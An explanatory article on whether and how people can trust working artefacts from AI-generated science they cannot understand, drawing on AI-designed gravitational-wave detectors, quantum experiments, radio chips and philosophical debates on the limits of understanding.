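# Using technology from AI-made science that humans cannot follow

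## Working technology from science that people cannot follow

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of scientific work, and people find some of the results hard to follow. A system might one day reach a theory that no human can understand. People could still benefit from such a theory if the system also delivered an artefact they could use: a device, drug, material, program or procedure. They would then have to decide whether to trust the artefact without an explanation. Philosophers, scientists and engineers disagree about what could replace the explanation, and some think nothing could.

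### An imagined battery

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagined that someone discovers the best material yet for storing energy. They wrote that it could transform batteries, but that chemists would have understood nothing new unless they could use the principles behind it elsewhere.

Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system for a battery cell that holds five times as much energy as present ones. The system searches the literature, runs simulations and directs a robotic laboratory for some weeks, and develops a new theory of how charge moves through layered solids. The theory contains quantities that no textbook names, and its derivation fills tens of thousands of pages. The system uses the theory to design a material with eleven layers, then writes ordinary building instructions that specify which powders to buy, how hot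 the oven must be and how long to wait between steps. A competent factory can follow the instructions without knowing any of the theory.

The factory builds a hundred cells, and they hold five times the energy. An engineer asks why the fourth layer has to be three atoms thick. The system returns a derivation that would take her a career to read. She asks for something shorter and gets a page of analogies. She can repeat them to a colleague, but she can't use them to predict what a layer four atoms thick would do, or how the cell will behave after ten winters in a parked car. The manufacturer has a recipe and a working product but no explanation that anyone can use, and it has to decide whether to sell the cells. This situation could arise even if the system is neither faulty nor deceptive, its theory is true, and the analogies are as good as analogies can be.

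### Why people may fail to follow

Legibility is how well people can read, check and act on a result. The engineer's result could lack legibility for four different reasons.

The argument may be too long for one person to read in a lifetime, even if a good student might be able to check any single step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of this famous conjecture about prime numbers is about 60,000 pages long.

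AI-made science may also be hard to follow because its concepts are new. A short argument can then be as hard as a long one, because the reader lacks the concepts it uses. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a mild form of this problem. Krenn's programs design physics experiments that no human had found, including very sensitive gravitational-wave detectors, and people usually need weeks to work out the physics behind such a solution.

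There may also be too many results for people to read, even if each is readable. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers on a single day in October 2026, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. The same article reports that the number of new papers on high-energy theory rose about 30% that year, after rising no more than 8% in any of the previous twenty years.

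Finally, nobody may ever have given the explanation. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who released the Riemann proof, published it as computer code with no paper in ordinary language, so his proof is hard to follow for two reasons. A firm might withhold an explanation as a trade secret. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes work by three researchers who attribute the growing density of AI prose to training that rewards correct and efficient answers more than answers that readers understand.

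The remedy depends on why people cannot follow the science. When an argument is too long, many people can divide it among themselves or have a machine check the steps. When there are too many results, people can select which ones to study, and when an explanation is missing, somebody can insist on one. New concepts have to be taught, and teaching might fail. If there is a limit to what people can follow that no amount of effort would move, it most likely lies in these new concepts, or in arguments so long that one person cannot grasp even the outline.

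### Understanding and opacity

"Not being able to follow" covers two conditions that philosophers of science keep apart. One concerns a theory, the other a process.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks gave the best-known account of what it means to understand a theory. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (2005), they call a theory intelligible if scientists can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". Scientists who understand a theory in this sense can see what it implies in a new case.

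Most people have a little understanding of gases. Someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of tiny particles in rapid motion can see why a sealed spray can should not lie near a fire. Heat speeds the particles up, they strike the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Daniel Bernoulli worked this out in 1738 and found that, at constant volume, the pressure grows as the square of the particles' speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the pressure. People can understand the danger without knowing this formula. They can also use the same picture to work out what happens when a piston squeezes the gas into half the space. The battery engineer has no such picture, so she cannot use what she knows about three atoms to work out what happens with four.

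De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) describe the test's limits in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*. Passing is sufficient but not necessary for a theory to be intelligible, and the test suits quantitative theories best. Intelligibility also depends on scientists' skills and background, so a theory that one generation finds unintelligible can be intelligible to the next. Bernoulli's theory had little effect for about a century because most scientists then believed in the caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance (*History and outlook of statistical physics*). Understanding a phenomenon also takes more than an intelligible theory. The explanation must fit the facts and be consistent, so an appealing summary that is wrong does not provide understanding.

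The factory's workers may well gain a more modest, practical kind of understanding. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart distinguishes grasping an explanation from having practical skill, and argues that people often master a method before anyone can explain it. Workers who handle the cells for years will learn which treatment ruins them. This knowledge is valuable, but it comes from cells that have already failed.

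The other condition is epistemic opacity, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that matters for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, quotes both definitions and argues that opacity comes in degrees, so the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or less opaque at a later time. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people who use them.

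Tomorrow's weather forecast is an everyday example. The computer divides the atmosphere into small regions and updates them in short steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains that such programs often combine separate simulations of clouds, currents and temperature, and use simplified formulas for whatever is too small or complex to represent. No forecaster could go through all the steps behind a prediction of rain at noon. Yet forecasters understand weather in de Regt and Dieks's sense, since they can look at a map and see roughly what is coming. So a process can be opaque while the theory behind it is intelligible. The reverse also happens, since a reader may check every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

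The battery has both problems. The engineer cannot understand its theory, and the process that produced the theory was opaque, as the workings of present AI systems generally are. With large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, neither users nor engineers can follow the steps that lead to an output as it appears, according to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026). But a buyer of batteries need not care about either problem in itself, only about what the cell will do.

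### What one may want to know about an artefact

The manufacturer may want to know that the cell works, that it is safe in all the conditions where people will use it, or that the theory is true. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

A hundred working cells are strong evidence that the design works. Some scientists value this kind of evidence more than an understanding of the mechanism. Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland, who ranks the reproducibility of a model's results above the model's interpretability. The hundred cells are much weaker evidence that the design is safe in all conditions, because no test programme covers every temperature, charger and accident. The cells may later be used in conditions that nobody tested, and such a difference between testing and use is called a distribution shift.

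A working artefact does not prove the theory behind it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to find the limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Physicists still accept that limit, though they have since abandoned the theory. A true theory also does not guarantee a good battery, since the factory may mix the powders wrongly.

In engineering, a specification is an exact statement of what an artefact must and must not do, for example that the surface of the cell stays below 60 °C whenever the air is between −30 and 50 °C. Verification means showing that the artefact meets its specification. Tests can show this in part. A mathematical proof can show it for every case the specification covers, but a proof about a physical device holds only as far as its world model, the mathematical description of the device's physical surroundings, is accurate. Validation means showing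 that the specification matches what people want and fits the real world.

Suppose nobody thought to limit the gas a cell gives off when a lorry crushes it. A cell could then meet every line of the specification and still poison the rescue crew. That would be a failure of validation, even though the verification contained no errors.

The missing explanation matters more here than on the test bench. A chemist who understood how the cell worked might have foreseen the gas before anyone crushed a cell. Scientific understanding lets people foresee cases they have not tried, including ones they have not thought to write down. Any substitute must either help people foresee such cases in some other way or keep the artefact out of situations where they would need to.

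### Ted Chiang's story

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined a whole society in the engineer's position. His one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table", which *Nature* printed on 1 June 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose minds come from a gene therapy given before birth, now do the new science. They share it by a direct neural transfer that ordinary brains cannot receive, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

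Human scientists have therefore turned to interpretation. Some decipher metahuman texts, and recent experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others reverse-engineer metahuman devices to learn the physics behind them, not to make rival products. A few observe metahuman laboratories from afar and argue about the strange neutrino signature of a collider under the Gobi Desert. The portable neutrino detector they use is itself a metahuman device, and they do not understand how it works.

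Critics in the story compare this work to researching bronze smelting when steel tools are readily available. The fictional editor replies that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as research did, and that people may notice uses the metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary mind to the metahumans' level.

The editor acknowledges the benefits of metahuman science early on but never discusses whether the devices are safe, and safety is most of the problem in the battery case. Nobody asks who tested the neutrino detector or what it might do in circumstances its makers did not foresee.

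### How close the problem is

Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues asked experts in theoretical physics for research problems that they had solved but never published, so that no AI model could have memorised the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 50 of these problems, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Without web search it answered 46 correctly. No other model solved the one problem it missed in both settings, whose solution depends on a play on the terms of the question.

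Astra's score was lower at first, at nearly 90%, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The researchers then gave the model the human solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes. It instead pointed out subtle errors in the human solutions, and the experts agreed after looking again. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now runs an old paper of his own through Astra every day. Raju plans no second version of the test. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans.

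None of this is yet science that people cannot follow, because a human had to solve each problem before it could go into the test. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" work, in which known techniques extend a known result, and they graded only the final answers. They add that AI agents had so far made no notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics, and that in their experience the agents had poor taste in choosing problems. Inventing a theory like the one behind the battery would take abilities beyond those the test measures.

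The corrections are more telling, because some of the errors were in the answer key that people were using to check the machine. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale when experts audited six older physics benchmarks. Most of the supposed model errors they examined came from wrong reference solutions, unclear questions or faulty grading. After repairs, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on one set of problems rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. In all these cases, the experts could see the mistake once they looked for it. If they had been unable to follow the theory, they would have had no way to tell whose answer was wrong.

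### What could take the place of understanding

The most hopeful view is that people can catch up with any theory, given time and help, so the gap is never permanent. A related view is that AI systems should have to teach what they find in a form that people can use. Others would rely on tests, arguing that a good enough record of performance justifies trust even if nobody can explain why the technology works. Advocates of machine-checked proof want each artefact to come with a formal proof that it meets its specification, written so that a simple program can check each step. Some people would refuse to use technology that nobody understands, at least where a failure could do serious or lasting harm.

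## Machine designs that worked before anyone could explain them

The battery is imaginary, but computer programs have already designed instruments and circuits that puzzled the people who ran the programs. The best-documented case is a set of designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Nobody has built one, so they have been shown to work only in simulation. But researchers have built a quantum experiment and radio chips designed by similar programs.

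### The search for a better detector

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time that spread out from violent events such as the collision of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) uses two L-shaped instruments in the United States to detect them, each with arms four kilometres long. A partly reflecting mirror called a beam splitter sends half of a laser beam down each arm, and mirrors at the far ends send the light back. A passing wave stretches one arm and shrinks the other, making their lengths differ by less than the width of a proton. This changes how the returning beams overlap and therefore how much light reaches the detector.

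Physicists spent decades on the design of LIGO's gravitational-wave detectors. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) led the team that optimised them in the mid-2000s. After LIGO recorded its first wave in 2015, he wanted to know whether a different design could do better, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025). He turned to software that Mario Krenn had first written to design tabletop experiments with light. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes the search that followed.

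The team wanted detectors more sensitive than Voyager, the human design for LIGO's next generation. The new designs had to respect similar practical limits, including mirrors no more than four kilometres apart and no heavier than 200 kilograms. One of the four targets was an all-purpose detector for frequencies between 20 and 5,000 hertz. The other three were detectors for narrower bands, where physicists expect signals from black holes that the first stars left behind, from exploding stars, and from the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, the very dense remnants of dead stars.

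Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million different layouts, and each layout has its own distances, reflectivities and laser powers to choose. That is too many to try one by one. An efficient search makes small changes and keeps those that improve the result. A program can adjust a mirror's reflectivity this way, but not the layout, because a mirror is either in the layout or not.

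The team solved this problem with a "quasi-universal interferometer", a square grid of cells that each contain a beam splitter with four mirrors around it. Light enters on three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can remove a mirror by gradually lowering its reflectivity. Many such adjustments can turn one layout into a completely different one. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. With the right settings, the grid reproduces Voyager.

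The search program, Urania, begins with a pool of thousands of grids, many of them with random settings, and runs a thousand optimisations at once. Each optimisation takes a grid from the pool, usually one of the better ones, and disturbs its settings a little. It adjusts them step by step in whatever direction raises the sensitivity. If the new version is better, it replaces the old one. Other routines meanwhile remove parts that make no difference. Sensitivity hardly changed for long periods, then jumped when the program found a new strategy. The whole search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or 171 years on a single processor core.

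### How the team checked the designs

Finesse, an open-source program from the LIGO community, calculated how sensitive each candidate would be. It uses the known physics of lasers and mirrors, so it can assess a layout that nobody has seen before.

The team calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies across each band. When they used fewer, Urania found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies that Finesse checked. Such a detector meets its specification but is nearly useless, because the specification does not match what the physicists want. The team also had to penalize designs that sent too much laser power through a mirror or onto a photodetector.

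Voyager is an all-purpose design, so a specialised detector might beat it in one band just by having better settings. Krenn and colleagues therefore re-tuned more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each target, so that any remaining advantage had to come from a new layout. In the lowest band, the new design at its best was 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only 2.2 times as sensitive as the re-tuned one.

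### The size of the gains

The largest average gain was for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, where the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it travels, so this detector could pick up the same kind of event from 4.1 times as far away. The volume of space within range grows with the cube of that distance, so if such events are equally common everywhere, the detector would record about 69 (4.1³) times as many.

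The final version of the paper, published in *Physical Review X* in April 2025, gives a somewhat lower figure. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* (Kuthunur, 2025) reports a 50-fold increase in observable volume, which corresponds to about 3.7 times the sensitivity. For exploding stars, the best design is 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager and would record about four times as many events. Nobody has yet detected a gravitational wave from an exploding star, so the actual number of events is hard to estimate.

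Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a much smaller number for the existing instrument. He said LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found. Even that gain would have let LIGO record a third to a half more events.

### Whether the detectors would work if built

All these gains are calculated, and the calculations leave out some effects. After simplifying its best designs, the team found that the search had not counted noise from heat in the mirror coatings, which would be unacceptable in the designs with very short light paths. The physicists knew to look for this noise. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the optimisation again.

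Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's group, lists several sources of noise that the search does not yet include. These include heat in the wires that hold the mirrors, small changes in the gravity of the surrounding ground, and the systems that keep the mirrors aligned. Adding them might change which designs come out best, according to the page. Manufacturing could also be difficult because some beam splitters would need a reflectivity within about 0.1% of the design value, though others could be off by 10% without harm.

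Most of the designs would not need new kilometre-long vacuum tubes or extreme changes at LIGO's sites, so physicists could try some of the ideas as upgrades. Until somebody does, the evidence for the detectors comes from simulations in Finesse. A physicist who trusts that software has reason to think the layouts are promising, but not yet that a finished instrument would perform as predicted.

### How far people understood the detectors

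The first outputs were incomprehensible. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they "looked like alien things or AI things" and had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". The team simplified the most promising ones by removing parts that had little effect and replacing some groups of mirrors with single mirrors. The team then worked out what the main parts of three designs do.

In LIGO, one laser shines into the beam splitter at the corner of the L. Most of the new designs that the team examined instead use two lasers, which feed light in through the arms and can be fairly weak. The all-purpose detector uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar arrangement in the 1980s. Keeping two lasers exactly in step might be too hard for current technology, but because the team understood what the lasers were for, it could suggest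 splitting the light of a single laser near the corner and steering it into both arms.

The all-purpose detector also sends the light through an extra three-kilometre stretch before measuring it. Light pushes on the mirrors in the arms, and random variations in this push normally add noise at low frequencies. The extra stretch lets the detector cancel much of that noise, as in a scheme that other physicists had published about twenty years earlier.

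This is probably the design that Adhikari described to Quanta Magazine. He said that it had a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, and that his team needed months to understand it. They concluded that the program was probably using principles that Russian physicists had identified decades ago but nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari said that the team "really needed the AI".

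In the detector for exploding stars, light bounces between two mirrors that weigh only ten grams each. Their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold, while the noise grows slightly. Krenn and colleagues describe this as a new generalisation of the optical spring, a known effect in which light pressure holds a mirror in place like a spring.

The design for neutron-star collisions is the least intuitive of the three. To get a version simple enough to explain, the team gave up half of its sensitivity. Because the volume of space a detector can observe depends on the cube of its sensitivity, the simplified version would record only about an eighth as many events. This shows that making a design easier to understand can measurably reduce its performance, but the case may be extreme, since Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that the designs simplified by hand can keep most of their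 advantage.

Krenn and Champion are gloomier. They write that even after half a year of analysis, the researchers could not understand "the underlying big picture". The researchers could calculate what the detectors would do but not see why they worked. Krenn and Champion are describing the new designs as a group ("more than a dozen"), not any particular one. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe* (2025) similarly reports that the team published 50 designs in an open collection, the Detector Zoo, and that many of the tricks in them were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

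Taken literally, Krenn and Champion's statement conflicts with a paper that explains three of the designs. The two accounts are compatible if the physicists could explain a few designs part by part but found no general idea that explained the rest. The German magazine Spektrum overstates the problem in saying, in *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, that nobody understands why the AI's solution works. Krenn's tone has varied. In an August 2025 lecture, *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*, he presented the detectors among computer-designed experiments from which "we can learn and understand new concepts".

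De Regt and Dieks's test also gives a mixed result. The suggestion to use one laser in place of two shows that the physicists could foresee the effect of a change, at least in the parts they had explained. For most of the Zoo, they would have to run Finesse again to see what a change would do.

Urania is a numerical optimiser and has no theory of its designs, so the physicists had to explain them themselves. They did so by recognising pieces of physics they already knew.

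The searches have since become much faster. Most of the original computing time went into running Finesse. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* describes a neural network that imitates Finesse. Using this network, a search can find better designs within hours than the older optimiser found in five days. The researchers still check the results with Finesse itself. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that improves its own search methods, and tests the team on the same kind of detector.

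Explanation has not sped up as much. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand such designs. If a search takes hours and an explanation takes months, unexplained designs will pile up even if physicists could eventually explain every one.

### A new way to entangle photons

Krenn's group succeeded more quickly with a quantum experiment, which another laboratory has built. Two photons, or particles of light, can be entangled, meaning they share a single quantum state. Measuring one seems to instantly determine the properties of the other, even if it is far away.

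In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle particles that had not started out in the same place, which physicists had long assumed was impossible. The method, now known as entanglement swapping, starts with two separate entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. The experimenter brings B and C together and detects them in a particular way, which destroys them. A and D are then entangled, although they have never interacted.

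In 2021 Krenn's team began designing experiments with a program named PyTheus. It represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points and connecting lines that stand for things such as the paths of photons and whether two photons have interacted. The team starts with a graph that covers all possible experiments of a certain size. PyTheus calculates how far the graph's output is from the quantum state the team wants, and changes the graph until the difference is zero.

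Krenn's student Sören Arlt used this method to look for the best way to swap entanglement, Quanta Magazine reports. The result looked nothing like Zeilinger's experiment. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn said. But the program had found a simpler arrangement that used ideas from another area, the study of interference among several photons. The team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the arrangement would produce the entanglement. In December 2024, Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

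Krenn had reacted in much the same way years before. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes him in a Vienna café in early 2016, poring over printouts from an earlier program, MELVIN. One solution made no sense to him, and he first thought the program had a bug. His suspicion was sensible, because the strange outputs of a search are often mistakes, like the detectors that were sensitive only at the tested frequencies. But a real discovery can look just as strange at first. Krenn's team could tell the two apart because they could use quantum theory to work out what the experiment would do.

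The entanglement experiment was probably also easier to understand than the detectors because it is smaller and has an exact goal. The graphs, which Krenn's group chose partly so that people could read the results, also help. The group began this approach with an earlier program, Theseus.

### Radio chips

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Algorithms have long helped to design ordinary processors, but people have continued to design radio chips by hand. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) describes this work as a "dark art" that takes years to master. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University taught an AI system to design the chips from scratch, without human templates.

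Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues published the method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. The engineer specifies how the circuit should treat a signal, and the system searches for a pattern of metal that will do it. A neural network predicts the behaviour of each pattern much faster than a full simulation, so the system can try many patterns and produce a design within minutes. The group then had chips made and measured how they performed.

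Toohey reports that the layouts look like QR codes and outperform human designs. Sengupta has continued the work and described it in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026.

Like the battery engineer who asked about the fourth layer, a radio engineer who looks at such a chip may find no simple reason why one small square is metal and its neighbour is empty. The engineer Adrian Thompson had a similar problem in the 1990s with a circuit that an evolutionary program had designed. But the radio engineer knows the laws that govern the currents in the metal. She can simulate the chip, change one square and simulate it again, and she can test the finished chip on a bench.

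### A formula for dark matter

Sometimes a machine finds a formula that is easy to read but hard to explain. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his collaborators trained a model to predict how dense clumps of dark matter are from the properties of other clumps nearby. Dark matter is the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. The system found a formula that fitted the data better than one people had made. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it "describes the data very well" but is "lacking the story about how you get there". Physicists can use the formula and compare it with new data, but without knowing why it works, they have less reason to expect it to hold for clumps unlike those in the original data.

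### Why people could check these designs

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari say that a search like theirs needs an enormous number of possible designs, an exact measure of which design is better, and a reliable and reasonably fast simulator. The need for a simulator limits how strange the results can be. Finesse contains only known physics, so the search can't favor a design for using an undiscovered law. All the detectors in the Zoo use standard optics, and only the arrangement is new.

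The physicists also did not have to trust Urania. As Krenn and Champion point out, people can verify such solutions with tools that do not depend on the algorithm that found them. For the entanglement experiment that tool was quantum theory, and for the radio chips it was the theory of electromagnetism. In each of these cases people had no explanation of the design, but they could predict what it would do using a theory that humans can understand.

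The imagined battery relies on science that chemists can't follow, so a simulator they wrote might not predict the cell's behaviour at all. The manufacturer could ask the AI system to write a better simulator, but would then have to decide whether to trust that too. Otherwise it would have to build cells and test them, which is slower than simulation and can't show in a few months how a cell will behave after ten winters.

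## Whether people could always catch up with the theory

Physicists could explain some of the detectors, after months of work, because the designs used familiar physics. The battery's theory would be new to everyone, so chemists would have to learn it from the beginning. Some thinkers hold that people could eventually learn any theory, while others suspect that there are true theories humans could never understand.

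### The argument that nothing is out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that human brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, reproduces the main passage. Deutsch later explained the argument at more length in *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

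A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the same by following the instructions one at a time. Deutsch infers that a human brain can fall short of another thinking machine only in speed and memory, and that people can make up for both with tools, as they have for centuries by writing things down. If somebody built a machine that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

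Rees might answer that some concepts need a special kind of brain, which aliens or AI systems have and people lack. Deutsch told Patel that a special part of a brain would still be a computer exchanging signals with the other parts, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and replace the part in a person born without it. The only remaining objection would be that superhumans can understand things that people never could, even with the help of any tool. Deutsch calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", because anyone could say it about anything.

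Deutsch doesn't claim that everybody will learn everything. He mentions a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Someone raised in a culture without modern logic or mathematics would have to learn much else before they could understand quantum computers. But Deutsch thinks these are problems of motivation and preparation, which people can overcome.

The history of education partly supports him. In the late seventeenth century only a few mathematicians could use calculus, and today many teenagers learn it at school, with textbooks and notation that took generations to improve. Ideas that once seemed absurd have also become ordinary. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes a reminder that the ideas that planets move, that microbes can kill and that solid objects are mostly empty once offended common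 sense as much as quantum mechanics does.

This record is biased, however, because the theories students have caught up with were all invented by people, so at least one person could already understand each of them. A theory from an AI system would not start out with a person who understood it, so the success of calculus teachers is weaker evidence that people could learn it.

### Following steps without understanding them

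The weakest part of Deutsch's argument is the move from running a program to understanding something. One participant in the online discussion imagines using an infinite notebook and unlimited time to compute a value of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but grows extremely fast. The participant could carry out every step and still be unable to say anything about the result. Another points out that a kindergarten child could learn the operations of formal logic without knowing why anyone would perform them.

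The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar point in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In principle, programmers could rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements. People could read each statement but would not understand the network any better. The battery engineer would be in the same position if she checked the system's derivation line by line and still could not tell what a layer four atoms thick would do.

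Yampolskiy also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This argument is weak because IQ scores rank people against one another. The absence of scores above 250 does not show that any concept requires one.

Deutsch replies to the first point that understanding is a kind of program too, so if an AI system understands the battery, a brain with enough extra memory could run that program. But a person who runs it with pencil and paper may be like the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and understands none of them. A participant in the discussion suggests that the result would be different if the extra hardware merged gradually with the person's own thinking. The person might then understand the theory, but might be no more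 able to explain it to an ordinary chemist than an adult is to explain semiconductor physics to a small child.

So Deutsch's argument may show that people could turn into beings who understand any theory, but that would be little help to a manufacturer whose engineers have ordinary brains.

### Concepts that people might be unable to form

The best-known account of a permanent limit on human understanding is the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the concept of an electron. McGinn saw no reason to assume that human minds, which are also products of biology, can understand everything.

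His main example is consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences, but he argued that people could not discover it by looking inward or by studying the brain. Looking inward reveals a pain, for instance, but not how the pain depends on nerve cells.

McGinn's account offers an answer to Deutsch's charge about the supernatural. McGinn imagined a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, and much of the physical world would therefore baffle it permanently, although nothing about atoms is supernatural. Deutsch could reply that people have escaped this limitation, since they have theories of atoms, but that does not prove that they have no others.

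Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitive. Physicists can't picture a particle in two places at once, yet they use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe such particles accurately. In the same way, scientists might find the true theory of consciousness and still be baffled by it.

This is a good reply to McGinn, but it doesn't help the battery engineer much. Physicists who work with quantum mechanics can often tell roughly what it implies for a new experiment before they calculate, so they understand it in de Regt and Dieks's sense even without a mental picture. The engineer also has a true theory, but she can't tell even roughly what it implies before calculating.

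In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a conclusion similar to McGinn's by considering how science develops. He held that a science depends on the bodies, senses and culture of the beings who do it, as well as on nature. Intelligent creatures that lived like moles might never develop optics, and jellyfish-like beings in a soupy sea might have a geometry without sizes or fixed shapes. Rescher concluded that humans, from their present position, could not understand the science of remote aliens.

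Rescher compared alien science to the human science of the remote future, which is equally inaccessible now. This makes his claim milder than McGinn's, since people will presumably understand that science when they get there. He also allowed that aliens might just manage to teach humans their science from the ground up, though they could not simply explain it. His argument therefore supports a long delay in human understanding better than a permanent limit on it.

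Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that alien minds would have more in common with human ones. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* he proposed a "sparseness principle", which says that when simple processes produce similar results, those results tend to be identical. Any mind that explores simple ideas should therefore find the same arithmetic. The principle is plausible for arithmetic but gives little reason to expect agreement on a theory that fills tens of thousands of pages.

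Present AI systems learn from human writing, so they start out much closer to people than Rescher's aliens. They may still use concepts that people lack. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them, and concepts that people cannot form at all. It argues mathematically that a model's internal states could have more possible properties than finite descriptions can pick out. This doesn't show that any model uses an indescribable property, which the paper leaves as a question for experiments.

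### Processes with no shortcut

Some questions may have no short answer for anyone. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do takes about as much work as running it step by step.

His examples include cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before. In rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when the cell itself and the right neighbour are both white. If the left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks random in many places. The rule is easy to learn, but if the process is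 irreducible, the only way to explain why a particular cell in the millionth row is black is to go through the whole calculation.

Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. He trained a network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples, showing it the first half of each pattern and having it predict the rest. It predicted the simple parts well but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The network was tiny by present standards, so its results are weak evidence about what a much larger one could do. Wolfram argues mainly from the general principle that nearly all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If so, no brain or machine can be systematically more sophisticated than the process it is trying to predict.

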